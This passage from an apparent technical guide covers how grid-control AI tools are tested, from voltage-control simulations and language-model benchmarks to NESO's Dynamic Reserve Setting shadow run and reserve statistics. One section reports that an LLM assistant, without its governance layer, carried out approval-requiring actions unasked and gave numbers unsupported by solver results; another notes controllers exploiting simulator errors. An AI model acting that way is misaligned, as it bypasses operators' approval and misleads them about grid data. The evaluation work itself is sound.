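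Counting how often the tool agrees with the operators doesn't require a simulator, but it measures only how well the tool imitates them. The tool would lose points for finding a better action than the operators took, and gain points for copying their bad habits.

Sequences of decisions are also difficult to test. Once the tool has opened the coupler at 14:00, the archived data from 14:01 onwards no longer match the grid it is controlling. Engineers can put the tool back into the recorded situation before each decision, but this tests single decisions and not their combined effect. They can instead let the simulation run on, but then its errors accumulate and they have to guess how operators and power stations would have responded.

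Robotics researchers have studied this problem for longer. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the absolute difference between a controller's expected performance in the two. If the coupler tool relieved 95% of overloads in simulation and 88% on the grid, its performance gap would be seven percentage points. To keep this gap small, a simulator only has to be accurate about whatever affects the controller's decisions.

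Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to simulator errors, because the controller learns whichever actions score highest, including those that work only because of an error in the simulator. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a controller built on a poor model performed well in simulation but failed in physical experiments, while one built on an accurate model still worked despite small mismatches between the model and the physical system.

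*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and Dekate, 2026), a study of traffic-light control, separately introduced mismatches in what the controller observes, how its actions take effect, how traffic responds, and the objective. All four kinds consistently made the controllers worse. The study also tried 18 remedies, but except for mismatches in the actions, a remedy that helped in one case could fail in another. Grids have equivalents of all four mismatches, such as a faulty voltage reading, a breaker that opens late, a wrong line rating, and a score that ignores wear on equipment. A team that has tested its tool against only one kind can't assume it will withstand the others.

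### The New England voltage-control study

In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested controllers on grid models of increasing size. Several team members work for ISO New England, the region's system operator, which also helped fund the research. Despite the title, all the tests were in simulation, unlike the work on a voltage controller in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) had tested an earlier controller of this type in tens of thousands of scenarios on the smallest model alone.

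The smallest model is the IEEE 14-bus system, a textbook grid with 14 nodes (engineers call them buses) and five generators. The next is a synthetic 200-bus grid based on Illinois, with 49 generators. The largest is ISO New England's node-breaker model, which represents individual circuit breakers and has about 21,000 buses. The researchers merged buses joined only by breakers, leaving about 1,200.

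In each episode, the controller tries to correct a grid whose voltages are outside their limits. A step earns a positive score if every voltage ends up between 95% and 105% of its nominal value, and a negative score otherwise. The controller receives a large penalty if any voltage is below 80% or above 120%, or if the power-flow calculation finds no solution. The final score is the average over the steps, so the controller does best by correcting every voltage in one step.

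| What the researchers varied | Grid models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the electrical impedance of lines during training: 8% or 20% on one line, or up to 20% either way on all lines | 14-bus and 200-bus | The controller still corrected the voltages, typically in one step. Power losses rose somewhat. |
| Fixed list of settings (the DQN algorithm) or continuous settings (DDPG) | 14-bus and 200-bus | DDPG learned faster and adapted better, above all when lines were out. DQN suited simpler grids. |
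| Line outages | 200-bus with 10 outages, New England with 20 | A third algorithm, SAC, kept voltages under control. |
| Outages absent from training | New England with 10 | SAC corrected every test case in one step. |
| Reward for leaving equipment alone | 200-bus | The controllers moved fewer devices. |

Performance rarely broke down. Incorrect impedance values reduced efficiency somewhat, and DQN handled outages less well than DDPG. These are good results, but the tests left out many of the difficulties of a real grid.

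The impedance test covers only one kind of model error. The researchers trained the controller on a model with impedance errors but every line in the right place, then tested it on the accurate model, which stood in for reality. At Ernestinovo, the coupler was missing from the network model, and an error of this kind could be much more harmful than a 20% error in an impedance. The researchers also did not repeat the impedance test on the New England model, where it would have been most informative.

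The outage tests on the New England model used 30 selected cases. The simplified grid has about 3,400 branches, so there are as many possible single outages and nearly 5.8 million possible double outages. The 5,000 test runs on new outages covered only ten, each with varying loads and generation. In some of the earlier runs, disconnecting a line cleared the voltage violations before the controller acted. Engineers should count these cases separately because they provide no evidence about the controller.

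Merging the buses is normal when calculating flows for one layout of the grid, but engineers have to redo it if an operator splits a substation. Shi and colleagues report no tests with split substations or bad measurements, and no comparison with the voltage control that ISO New England already uses. The simulations calculate the steady state after each action, so they can't show whether a controller would act in time during an event as fast as the Iberian blackout.

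In the test with the extra reward, controllers trained towards the same objective behaved very differently, which the researchers don't discuss. The 200-bus grid had 17 transformers with tap changers, mechanical devices that adjust voltage in steps and wear out with use. Without the extra reward, three trained controllers moved an average of 15 to 16 of the 17 in each case, which no operator would accept. With the largest reward for moving fewer, two of them moved an average of 10 or 11. The third seems to have moved fewer than six, though the published counts cover only 6,133 of its 10,000 cases, presumably because the others needed fewer than five moves. Because of this variation, a backtest validates only the trained controller that was tested, and engineers have to repeat it after retraining, even if the code hasn't changed.

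### Running outside code on a copy of the control room

Vendors used to develop most control-room software privately. Machine-learning tools often begin as open-source projects or university research, so system operators have to test code they didn't write. They need to test it under realistic conditions while keeping it isolated from the live system.

Getting data is a major obstacle. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* that utilities hesitate to give researchers their network models because these could show an attacker where the grid is weak, and operational data could help someone manipulate the market. Cremer and colleagues surveyed about 110 experts, just over half of them from system operators and utilities. Only 30% would support joint projects by sharing data, and half of those would want it anonymised. Renaming substations does not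 affect a test, but changing the network to disguise it alters the power flows. For a tool that recommends switching, it is probably better to run the code where the data is held than to send the data out.

Even the company's own data may not be ready for a backtest. In the same survey, 65% of respondents named poor data or missing links between data sources as a barrier. For instance, the measurement archive and the outage schedule may use different names for the same transformer, and somebody has to match them before a backtest can account for which equipment was out of service.

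Developers then need to test the code in a copy of the operational environment. A research prototype may run on tidy files with the newest software packages, while the control room has older packages and data that arrives late. Cremer and colleagues warn that such mismatches reduce performance and can send a nearly finished tool back to an earlier stage of development. In their survey, 40% of respondents had found it difficult to integrate AI projects with existing systems.

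One such copy is RTAG, which Choi and colleagues built at the US laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. It runs a commercial energy management system from GE with full network models like those used in control rooms. Its model of the western North American grid covers 8,387 substations, and it can replay years of real-time data from that grid, including heavy summer and winter loads. It has only days of data for the Southwest Power Pool's area, which is too little to test a tool through the seasons. A system operator without anything on this scale could start with its operator training simulator, which can load a snapshot of the real grid. Control rooms have had such simulators since the 1970s.

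Version control means recording the exact code, trained model, training data, network model and solver settings that produced each result. Without this record, engineers can't tell whether a score improved because of the tool or because a colleague corrected a line rating. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on grid problems, fixed the simulator release, solution method, error tolerance and maximum number of iterations. It also ran each trial calculation on a fresh copy of the grid so that one attempt couldn't affect the next.

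### Scoring a language-model assistant

An assistant that answers typed questions can give an almost unlimited range of answers. When asked how to relieve an overloaded line, it may offer one of several workable plans, or a plan that reads well but overloads another line. Comparing its text with a single reference answer would reject good plans, and a second language model acting as judge may reward fluent writing. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) instead requires the assistant to return its decision as structured data. A program then recalculates the physics, ignoring the assistant's explanation, and gives a score of zero to any plan that breaks a hard limit.

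The benchmark has 41 kinds of task, from calculating fault currents to restoring supply. In June 2026 the strongest assistants averaged at least 0.97 out of 1, so these small problems barely distinguish between them. Weaker models still made serious mistakes, such as calculating a fault current a thousand times too small. The software around the model also affected scores. The open model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 in one program and 0.44 in another. A system operator therefore has to test the assistant inside the software its operators will use, and again when the model or the software changes.

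The scoring program can also be wrong. In one task, all three assistants located a fault in the same section of the network, and the program marked them wrong because it had misplaced the fault indicators by one position. The benchmark's reference solution contained the same mistake, so it matched the program's answer. Trashchenkov suggests that when every assistant fails a task in the same way, engineers should suspect the test first. A backtest can have the same problem if engineers use one simulator both to train a tool and to grade it.

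### Assistants that call a solver

A language model can make arithmetic mistakes, and a power-flow calculation on a large grid requires solving thousands of equations together. Many designs therefore have the model pass each request to a conventional solver and explain the result. In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026), the agents work this way with PSS/E, an established commercial simulator, through an interface that controls which functions and data they can access.

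The easiest tests check whether the model can use the solver and report what it finds. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) uses 150 multiple-choice questions about solved networks. These are simple to mark, but operators don't ask multiple-choice questions. In *AgentiGrid* (2026), four models ran simulations in 120 sessions. In every session, the model issued the right commands and its simulation matched one that a person had designed. The task was relatively simple, but the repetition is valuable because a language model can respond differently to the same request.

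Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant on a 35-bus model of the Greek transmission grid. A separate software layer allows only listed tools, limits the number of steps, requires approval before any action with outside effects, and copies the numbers in each answer directly from the solver's results. They ran 118 tasks five times each with a small open model. The model chose the right tool and settings in 96.5% of the runs that tested this, and completed 93.7% of all runs. The layer enforced its rules every time. Without the layer, the same model carried out, without asking, every action that needed approval, and the solver's results fully supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers.

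An operator could easily miss the remaining mistakes. In 11 runs the assistant retrieved the wrong data series, day, hour or number of records. The figures were real but were not the ones requested, such as the solar forecast when the operator had asked for wind. The layer shows the source and time beside each number, so a careful reader could notice the error. In three other runs the model proposed an action on one line when the request named two. The approval button protects the grid from such a proposal only if the operator compares the proposal with the request before pressing it. In these tests a program played the operator and approved the proposals automatically.

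Finding a remedy for a grid problem is harder than looking up a result. Mansutti and colleagues gave seven models 46 cases on each of two test grids. In every case, the power-flow calculation had no solution because the grid lacked reactive power, the component of alternating-current power that supports voltage. The models could adjust generator voltages, change transformer taps and switch voltage-support equipment. Models that could try an action in the solver and see the result generally did better than those that had to name all their actions in advance. Dividing the work among several agents raised the cost without consistently improving the results.

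A model could succeed in this benchmark while some voltages were outside the normal range, because the researchers left voltage limits out of the definition of success and reported them separately. They ran each combination of model, design and case only once, partly because the whole set had already cost about $978. One of the tools also tried up to 12 actions and ranked them, so some of the models' success came from the tool. A script that always took the top-ranked action would be a good baseline for measuring how much the language model adds.

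A simple script beat the language models in *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026). The task was to find the 20 most damaging double outages on a 39-bus grid, and a model could check only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs in the solver. A hidden program then recalculated the results and gave a model credit only for outages it had both checked and submitted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 on average, though its results varied widely between versions of the grid. The script, which checked pairs of the most heavily loaded lines, found 52%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but a system operator should still confirm that any assistant beats the script before giving it this job.

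These benchmarks use small grids and clean data. The double-outage test used a simplified calculation without voltage limits, and none of the benchmarks tested an assistant over a long shift during which the grid changes between questions. RTE has tried its assistant on real-size grids, but *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* reports only preliminary tests, in which the assistant completed a multi-step N-1 analysis. RTE's software also filters and summarises large results before passing them to the model, so engineers have to check that the filter never removes a violation that matters. RTE plans to test the tools without a language model first, then the assistant's complete workflows, and finally how staff use it.

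That last step is missing from all the evaluations published so far in 2026 that this section has covered.

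## Running the tool in shadow mode beside the existing method

In shadow mode, the tool runs on live data while the existing method keeps making the decisions, and engineers compare the two afterwards. A backtest uses data that engineers have had time to prepare, but in shadow mode the tool has to cope with late measurements and broken feeds, and it has to answer before anyone knows the outcome.

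Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), called National Grid ESO until October 2024, planned a shadow run of Dynamic Reserve Setting, a machine-learning tool that recommends how much reserve to hold. It has published much more about the model and its backtests than about the shadow run, so the case is more useful for designing a trial than for judging how one turned out.

### Connecting the tool to live data

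The tool should read a copy of the live data through an account that can't write to any control-room system. Using a copy also protects the energy management system, because an inefficient query on the live database could slow the programs operators depend on. The copy must keep the delays and errors of the original feed. If a nightly job cleans the data first, the shadow run takes longer than a backtest without testing anything more.

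A tool's output can affect the grid indirectly. The need to block breaker commands from the coupler tool is obvious. A reserve tool sends no such commands, but if a scheduling program or a purchasing spreadsheet picks up its figure, the tool helps decide which power stations run the next day. The plan for Dynamic Reserve Setting included an automatic upload of its results to control-room systems, according to National Grid ESO's *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* (2022). Engineers would have to disable this kind of upload during a shadow run. They should also list every program and person with access to the output, and confirm on a test system that the tool's figures go no further than the log.

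A system with several parts can enter shadow mode piece by piece. NESO's *Volta Programme* (2025), a roadmap for new AI tools in the British control room, schedules two components to run in shadow mode there in 2026, followed by the complete system in 2027.

### What to log

The log should hold the inputs, model version and output, as well as the time of the newest input, the time the tool finished and its deadline. The software should write this record immediately, to a file that the developers can't edit. The first version of Dynamic Reserve Setting had to produce its figures by 11:00 for the 24 hours starting at 05:00 the next day. If a figure arrives at 11:20, engineers should count it as late even if it is accurate, because in real use staff would have had to act without it.

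The log should also record what the existing method recommended for the same half-hour and what operators did with that recommendation, since an experienced operator may add a few hundred megawatts before a storm. Engineers can then tell whether the tool is better than the existing method alone, better than the existing method with operators' adjustments, or neither. They have to score all three against the same calculation of what happened.

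Missing runs need records too. The scheduler can create an entry for each run in advance and mark it later as on time, late, failed or withheld because conditions were outside the tested range. A tool that misses 2% of the 17,520 half-hours in a year misses about 350, far more than Dynamic Reserve Setting's target of around 50 half-hours of shortfall a year. If engineers score only the completed runs, they may leave out some of the most important hours, because a storm that makes forecasting difficult can also take out the weather stations.

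Late reruns can easily hide gaps by accident. The developers of Dynamic Reserve Setting suggested that the system might rerun a script later if it fails because data is unavailable. This is sensible in normal service, but in a shadow log engineers have to mark the rerun as late, because it may have used information that arrived after the deadline. They should also start a new series of results whenever they change the model, even to fix a bug. Otherwise the final score will combine results from different versions and won't measure the performance of any one of them.

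### Whether operators should see the output

If operators can't see the tool's output, their decisions stay independent of it, but nobody learns whether they understand the display or what information the tool lacks. For example, an operator who saw a recommendation might notice at once that it relies on a power station with a history of starting late.

Seeing the tool's output may change what operators do. Suppose the existing method calls for 3,500 MW of reserve and the tool recommends 3,100 MW. An operator who trusts the tool may not add their usual margin, and the log will then no longer record what would have happened without the tool. The problem is more serious with the coupler tool, because an operator who reads "open the coupler" and does so has put the tool into advisory mode without the training and checks that stage requires.

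If operators see the tool's output, the effect on the comparison depends on the task. Engineers can score a reserve recommendation like a forecast, because the amount of reserve operators hold hardly affects the forecast errors. If the old method is a fixed table, its values also stay the same, and only the record of operators' adjustments to them becomes unreliable. With a switching tool, the outcome on the grid changes too.

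National Grid ESO chose to show the output. Its 2022 *Network Innovation Allowance Project Completion Report* explains that the people who use reserve recommendations would explore the results in shadow mode and suggest improvements. This was reasonable for reserve. For a switching tool, it would probably be better to hide the output at first, to allow the comparison, and then show it to collect feedback. The company could instead show operators the recommendations the day after, when they can no longer act on them. In either case, the log should record who opened the display and when.

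### How Great Britain set reserve before

National Grid ESO recalculated its reserve requirements twice a year, when the clocks changed. Its *ESO Reserve Reform* (2024), a presentation to companies that sell reserve, explains that staff built lookup tables from three years of data and agreed them before each season. During the season, the basic requirement for upward reserve (capacity to raise supply) depended only on the time of day and whether it was a weekday or weekend, with a minimum of 400 MW. A separate table covered wind. The basic requirement for downward reserve (room to cut supply when there is too much) was the same for every half-hour.

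This method was easy to explain because staff assigned each part of the total to a named "pot", such as wind or solar. But forecasts are much less reliable on some days than on others, and apart from the allowance for wind, the figures in the tables were the same whether the weather was settled or changeable.

### Predicting how wrong the forecasts will be

In spring 2021 the company hired the Smith Institute, a British mathematical consultancy, to find out whether machine learning could do better. Evans, Kalair and colleagues trained the resulting models on data from January 2018 to September 2021 and describe them in *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2022).

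The models predict the total error that reserve has to cover in each half-hour. This total is the sum of the errors in the solar, wind and demand forecasts, a measure of how far power stations fell short of their declared capacity, and changes in the flows on interconnectors, the cables to neighbouring countries. If demand is 700 MW above forecast and wind output is 500 MW below, but power stations have 200 MW more to spare than expected, the total error is 1,000 MW. Because the errors partly offset each other, the system operator needs less reserve than if it prepared for the worst case of each at the same time.

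The power-station part of this sum depends on some debatable rules. If a generator produces over 10% less than it should, the calculation assumes that something has broken and it could not have produced any more. Evans and colleagues note that this rule suits large coal plants better than batteries. They also set a wind farm's error to zero whenever the system operator had told it to change its output, so that the operator's own decisions don't count as errors. This probably removes some real forecast errors from the data on windy days, when the operator tells many wind farms to cut back. A team planning a shadow run should settle rules like these beforehand, because changing them later changes the score of every past recommendation.

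The target was for the total error to exceed the recommended reserve in only one half-hour in 365, or about 0.3% of half-hours. That is about 48 half-hours a year, more than a reader thinking in days might expect from "1 in 365". The company expresses its risk tolerance in events, and one event can last several half-hours, so Evans and colleagues left it to the company to work out which percentage matched its tolerance.

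To reach such a target, the models use quantile regression, which estimates a level that the outcome will exceed with a chosen probability. If the recommendation is *q* and the actual error is *y*, the penalty during training is:

- 0.997 × (*y* − *q*) if the reserve is too small
- 0.003 × (*q* − *y*) if it is too large

Each missing megawatt therefore carries the same penalty as 332 surplus megawatts. Training raises the recommendation until another megawatt would add as much penalty in the ordinary half-hours as it removes in the rare bad ones, which happens when 99.7% of half-hours have enough reserve. This level is hard to estimate because it depends on rare events. Only about 200 of the dataset's approximately 66,000 half-hours lie beyond it, and many of those belong to the same few episodes.

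The models are ensembles of decision trees, which the team built with a program called LightGBM. A neural network performed about as well but took far more computing power to train. For upward reserve the models used nine inputs:

- time of day, month, day of the week, and whether it was a bank holiday
- national demand a day earlier
- forecast output of the wind farms on local networks, as a share of their capacity
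- the change in the equivalent solar figure from one half-hour to the next
- how much wind-speed forecasts differed between weather stations
- the change in the average wind-speed forecast from one half-hour to the next

The team trained 24 models, one for each lead time from one to 24 hours, because a forecast made a day ahead has larger errors than one made an hour ahead. By 2023 the team had reorganised the models around the decisions staff make. According to National Grid ESO's *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* (2023), one model forecast five days ahead, using only calendar and time-of-day inputs, to give the market a general idea of what the company would buy. Another ran at 06:00 for the morning reserve auction, a third ran at 11:00 for the day-ahead view, and a fourth forecast six hours ahead so that operators could plan extra reserve.

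### Explaining each recommendation

The control room insisted on knowing why the model had produced a given figure. The developers used SHAP, a method from game theory that divides a model's output among its inputs. SHAP starts from the model's average output and measures how the output changes as each input is set to its actual value. The size of a change can depend on which inputs were set before it, so SHAP averages the changes over the possible orders to get each input's contribution. The average output plus these contributions equals the recommendation.

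For 18:30 on 2 June 2021, the average was 3,553 MW and the recommendation was 3,995 MW. Wind on the local networks added 473 MW, the time of day took off 114 MW, the expected change in wind speed added 93 MW, and the differences between weather stations added 89 MW. The other five inputs together took off about 99 MW. Operators no longer needed the old pots to get a breakdown. The method would still work if the developers replaced the decision trees with another kind of model.

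In National Grid ESO's example of a stormy day, the recommendation was about 700 MW above the baseline at noon, when the wind was gusty and the cloud heavy. In the evening, when the wind had dropped and there was no solar output to forecast, it was about 50 MW below the baseline. An operator can check recommendations like these against the weather.

A SHAP figure describes how the model used an input, not how much error that input will cause on the grid. Many of the inputs move together, and Kalair (2024) warns in the project's final report, *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, that nobody can isolate the exact influence of one of them. For example, time of day, season and air temperature all carry information about sunshine, so a model with no solar input can still respond to the sun. The 473 MW figure for wind could be different in an equally accurate model with other inputs.

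### Why the reported savings differ

The project's reports give very different savings, and each report used a different comparison.

| Report | Upward reserve recommended | Compared with | How often reserve fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 MW more on average | The seasonal method | 0.43% of half-hours, against 2.66% for the seasonal method |
| 2023 | 380 MW less | The existing method | Closer to the target, but without a figure |
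| 2024 | 266 to 541 MW less, depending on the model | An equivalent model with fixed levels | 0.6% to 1.1%, against a target of 0.3% |

The tool's 2022 result looks excellent. With almost the same volume as the old method (3,546 MW against 3,536 MW), it had shortfalls about one-sixth as often. Its shortfalls were also smaller, averaging 397 MW against 744 MW or 774 MW (the report gives both figures), and the largest was 1,490 MW against 4,406 MW. The old method's shortfalls had become more common between 2018 and 2021, as one might expect, since its tables always use past years' data while the grid is changing.

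The comparison scored the two methods against different outcomes, though, because the developers had changed the definition of the total error. Ten of the old method's 20 worst half-hours fell in the test data, and the model's reserve was enough in nine of them and 16 MW short in the other. But the "actual" errors for those half-hours were very different under the new definition, so this doesn't show that the model would have prevented the shortfalls. The developers had also chosen the test days at random, so one day of a two-day storm could be in the training data and the other in the test data.

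The 2023 report has a different result, with 380 MW less upward reserve and no change in downward reserve. By then the developers had data on sudden power-station failures, known as trips, and had excluded trips from the error the models predict. They had also chosen new inputs, retuned the models and built separate ones for different purposes. Excluding trips makes the total error smaller, so some of the 380 MW reduction may come from the new definition of error rather than better predictions. The report doesn't separate the two effects.

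Kalair's report covers an extension of the project that tested whether new data would improve the models. The extension used a stricter backtest, which trains a model on data up to a certain date, tests it on the period that follows, then moves the date forward and repeats. The model that looks six hours ahead fell short in 0.6% of half-hours and saved 266 MW. The 08:00 model fell short in 0.8% and saved 355 MW. The 11:00 model saved the most, at 541 MW, but also fell short most often, in 1.1% of half-hours, which is about 190 a year where the target allows about 50. Results for downward reserve were steadier, with shortfalls of 0.5% to 0.6% and savings of 150 to 209 MW, although two of the three savings cover only lead times of up to ten hours.

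A reserve saving means little without its shortfall rate, because it is easy to save reserve by accepting more risk. In one experiment, Kalair added data on the carbon intensity of the electricity supply to the 11:00 model, which raised the saving from 541 MW to 882 MW but nearly doubled shortfalls to 2.1%. With European weather data, shortfalls fell to 0.5%, but the saving fell to 12 MW. With one version of the data on the generation mix, shortfalls also fell to 0.5%, and the model still saved 388 MW.

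These experiments used actual values, which nobody would have known in advance, to find out how much a perfect forecast would be worth. The results can help the company decide which forecasts to buy or improve, but they do not show what the tool would save in use. None of the upward-reserve models in the report got shortfalls below 0.5%, so the saving at the intended level of risk is unknown and could be much smaller than the headline figures. Whether a rate of 0.6% really misses a 0.3% target also depends on how many separate episodes the shortfalls came from.

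The company and its contractor most often quote a reserve reduction of about 300 MW. National Grid ESO's undated news item *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* gives this figure, and Kalair attributes it to the project's first phase. Neither source shows the calculation, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the 2022 report, in which the model recommended slightly more reserve than the old method.

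A shadow run could settle most of this by applying one definition of error to both methods, on days not used to develop either one, and reporting the volume and the shortfalls together.

### Data cleaning and shift work

Preparing the data took two thirds of the first phase. Some sources used Greenwich Mean Time and others local time, so they were an hour apart every summer. Some files were missing, and the developers had to agree with the company on which generators to count.

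One of their repairs shows why a live run is necessary. For some periods there were no demand forecasts more than 18 hours ahead, so the developers filled the gap with the earliest forecast they had. This was a form of leakage, because a model predicting 24 hours ahead then learned from a forecast that hadn't been made at the time of the prediction. In live operation that forecast would be missing.

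National Grid ESO concluded that the cleaning had not delayed the project, but the team had to drop the dashboard planned for the first phase. The shadow run was meant to let people explore the results, so it had to wait for a display. By July 2023 the company had a working dashboard and a database that took data directly from its own systems. An extension that included further testing and new models had cost another £417,000.

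The control room's staff were hard to consult because they worked shifts while the project team kept office hours, and they were often too busy for meetings during a shift. The company used a control engineer on secondment to an office team, who still worked one shift a week and rotated through all the shift teams, to pass the operators' opinions on to the developers. Other companies could copy this cheap arrangement, although it relies on one person to represent everybody's views fairly.

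Operators disagreed about how the dashboard should look, so the developers let users choose the model, the time horizon, a graph or a table, and the percentage of shortfalls they will accept. The adjustable risk level is useful to an expert, but it complicates a shadow run. If one operator looks at the 99% level and another at the 99.7% level, they see different recommendations, so their opinions of the tool aren't comparable. Engineers should choose one level in advance to score and log which level each user viewed.

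### From trial to real purchases

According to the news item, the tool would run in parallel with the existing one for up to a year before the company adopted it. National Grid ESO still described the shadow run as a future step in a July 2023 report. The next February, it told reserve sellers that the model "will be used to inform" how much it bought in a new daily auction called Balancing Reserve. The first auction was due on 12 March 2024, less than eight months after the July report, so the tool could not have run in shadow mode for a full year before then.

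However, the model was not essential on the first day, because the company planned to begin by buying a flat 400 MW of upward reserve and 400 MW of downward reserve for every half-hour. It would then buy a larger amount that varied over the day on a fixed pattern, and only later an amount that changed with conditions. Before each increase, it would consider competition in the auction, the effect on other markets, costs, and feedback from sellers and the control room. This is a sound way to introduce a new market and limits the harm a bad recommendation could do, but none of these factors concerns the model's accuracy.

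The evidence on what happened next is indirect. National Grid ESO's *Balancing Reserve Auction Requirement Forecast* is a public dataset of the reserve volumes the company expected to need. Its medium-term version lacks detailed wind and solar forecasts, while its day-ahead version uses the latest information. The two versions correspond closely to the five-day and morning models in the 2023 report, which suggests that Dynamic Reserve Setting produced them, although the dataset's description doesn't name the tool.

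Later accounts conflict on whether the model is in live use. NESO, describing its follow-up project on regional reserve, says the national model "has delivered" savings of hundreds of megawatts per half-hour compared with the previous method. But the Smith Institute's *Using explainable AI to reduce risk and improve efficiency*, which is undated but uses the operator's new name, still describes NESO's current approach as static. It puts the saving at over 300 MW once the model is in live use. NESO's *End-Scheme Incentives Report* (2025), which covers its performance for the regulator, dates the launch of Balancing Reserve to April 2024 and doesn't mention the model in its account of reserve.

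The model has most likely informed the auction volumes since some time after March 2024. It is unclear whether the model has also replaced the seasonal tables for the total requirement, most of which was initially outside the auction. None of these accounts gives the date of the change, the length of the shadow run, the number of failed runs, or a shortfall rate from live operation. This makes it impossible to check the claim of delivered savings, because a reduction of hundreds of megawatts could be an improvement or just an increase in risk.

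Spending figures don't help either, because they depend on prices and new services as well as on the volume of reserve. Reserve cost £392 million in 2025, more than the year before, according to NESO's 2026 roadmap for its markets. That is about £7.5 million a week, which casts some doubt on the Smith Institute's estimate that the model could save millions of pounds a week when energy prices are high. Even a saving of £2 million a week would be more than a quarter of the total.

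The auction has since moved to the afternoon, after more than a year of morning auctions. The first afternoon auction was on 29 October 2025, according to NESO's *Balancing Reserve* page. The developers had tuned a model to run at 06:00 for the morning auction. In the afternoon, newer forecasts are available and lead times are shorter, so a careful team would run the model in shadow mode on the new schedule before relying on it.

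### Extending the model to regional reserve

A national total doesn't specify where the reserve should be. If the lines out of Scotland are full, spare capacity there can't help with a shortage in the south of England. In September 2024, NESO began a project to build models that recommend how much reserve to hold in each part of the country.

The team again had to start by preparing the data. Measurements and forecasts used different geographical labels, such as network nodes, regional boundaries and the substations where local networks connect, and the team had to assign them all to consistent regions. It then gave each regional model both national and local inputs. In the early results, national inputs remained important, and the useful local ones included demand forecasts and their past errors, wind forecasts and air temperature.

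Regional figures can't simply replace the national one, because errors in different places partly cancel out. Suppose four regions have independent errors of the same typical size. If each region holds enough reserve to cover 99.7% of its own half-hours, the four together hold about twice what the country needs for the same level of risk. NESO hopes to save money by letting neighbouring regions share reserve, but this only works while the lines between them have spare capacity. A regional model therefore needs forecasts of both network congestion and errors.

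A shadow run would also need a different comparison, because the old method produced only national figures. A simple baseline would divide the national requirement among the regions in fixed shares.

NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* page lists the project as complete, with a planned end date of January 2026 and spending of £700,000. The documents on the page are the registration form and an August 2025 progress report, both written before there were any results. NESO plans to consult in 2027 on buying reserve by location, so it has time to run the regional models in shadow mode for a full year before any purchases depend on them.

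## Judging the results and deciding how long to run

After some months in shadow mode, engineers have to decide whether the tool is better than the existing method and whether they have enough evidence to be sure. The second is harder, because the worst failures are rare and a year of records may contain none.

### Comparing the methods on the same half-hours

Weather affects both methods, so engineers should compare them over the same half-hours, subtracting the tool's error from the existing method's error in each one and then averaging the differences. If they instead compared the tool's results from a calm spring with the existing method's results from the winter before, the tool would probably look good whatever its quality. Pairing also reduces the amount of data needed. If the two methods' errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the variance of the result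 to a tenth of what two separate periods would give.

A tool can still perform better by luck. The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which measures how much that average would vary from one trial to the next. If the methods were equally good, the result would be above 2 or below −2 in about one trial in 20. The test assumes that each half-hour is independent of the last, but forecast errors tend to persist. The Diebold–Mariano test corrects for this by including the correlations between nearby half-hours in the standard error.

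IEA Wind's *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions Part 3* (2019), a guide by forecasting specialists, suggests this kind of test or the bootstrap. In a bootstrap, engineers build many artificial trial periods by sampling at random from the real one and see how much the result varies. If the errors are correlated, they should sample blocks of several days rather than single half-hours.

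If one forecast is missing for a period, the guide recommends leaving that period out for every method, so that a vendor can't improve its score by skipping difficult days. This is fair in a contest between vendors, but in a shadow run it hides the tool's outages. Engineers can first compare the half-hours that both methods covered, to see which is more accurate. They can then repeat the comparison with the tool's gaps filled by the fallback's figures, to see what the control room would have received.

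### When a better average hides worse bad days

Suppose the existing method is wrong by 300 MW in every half-hour, while the tool is wrong by 200 MW in 99% of half-hours and by 5,000 MW in the rest. The tool's average error is 248 MW, which is 17% lower, but in about 175 half-hours a year the operator has to deal with an error of 5,000 MW. The existing method is better on root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, at 300 MW compared with 538 MW for the tool.

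The right measure depends on how much harm each error does. Dynamic Reserve Setting's training penalty is the same for one missing megawatt as for 332 surplus ones, and engineers could score both methods in the same way. However, one shortfall of 1,500 MW would then score the same as fifteen shortfalls of 100 MW. An operator can often cover 100 MW by calling on another plant, while a shortage of 1,500 MW could mean cutting off customers. The penalty used for scoring should therefore rise faster than the shortfall.

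Too much caution also has drawbacks, and people disagree about how to weigh them. *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (AEMO, 2024) describes a consultation on the model that helps Australia's market operator, AEMO, decide when to declare a lack of reserve. Three respondents wanted the model's confidence level cut from 95% to 50%, arguing that false alarms could set off emergency reserve contracts. AEMO kept 95% and deferred the question to a later review.

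California has an unusually well-documented comparison. In February 2023 its system operator, CAISO, changed how it calculates the reserve for errors in very short-term net-load forecasts. The old "histogram" method took past errors for the same hour of the day and picked a level that 97.5% of them had stayed below. The new method, a form of quantile regression, also uses the current forecasts of demand, wind and solar. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, ran both on the same eight months for CAISO's market monitor. These are the results for upward reserve in the 15-minute market:

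| | New method | Old method |
|---|---|---|
| **All hours:** average reserve | 1,367 MW | 1,510 MW |
| Intervals with enough reserve | 96% | 97% |
| Average size of a shortfall | 320 MW | 310 MW |
| **Evening peak:** average reserve | 1,765 MW | 1,801 MW |
| Intervals with enough reserve | 95% | 96% |
| Average size of a shortfall | 424 MW | 375 MW |

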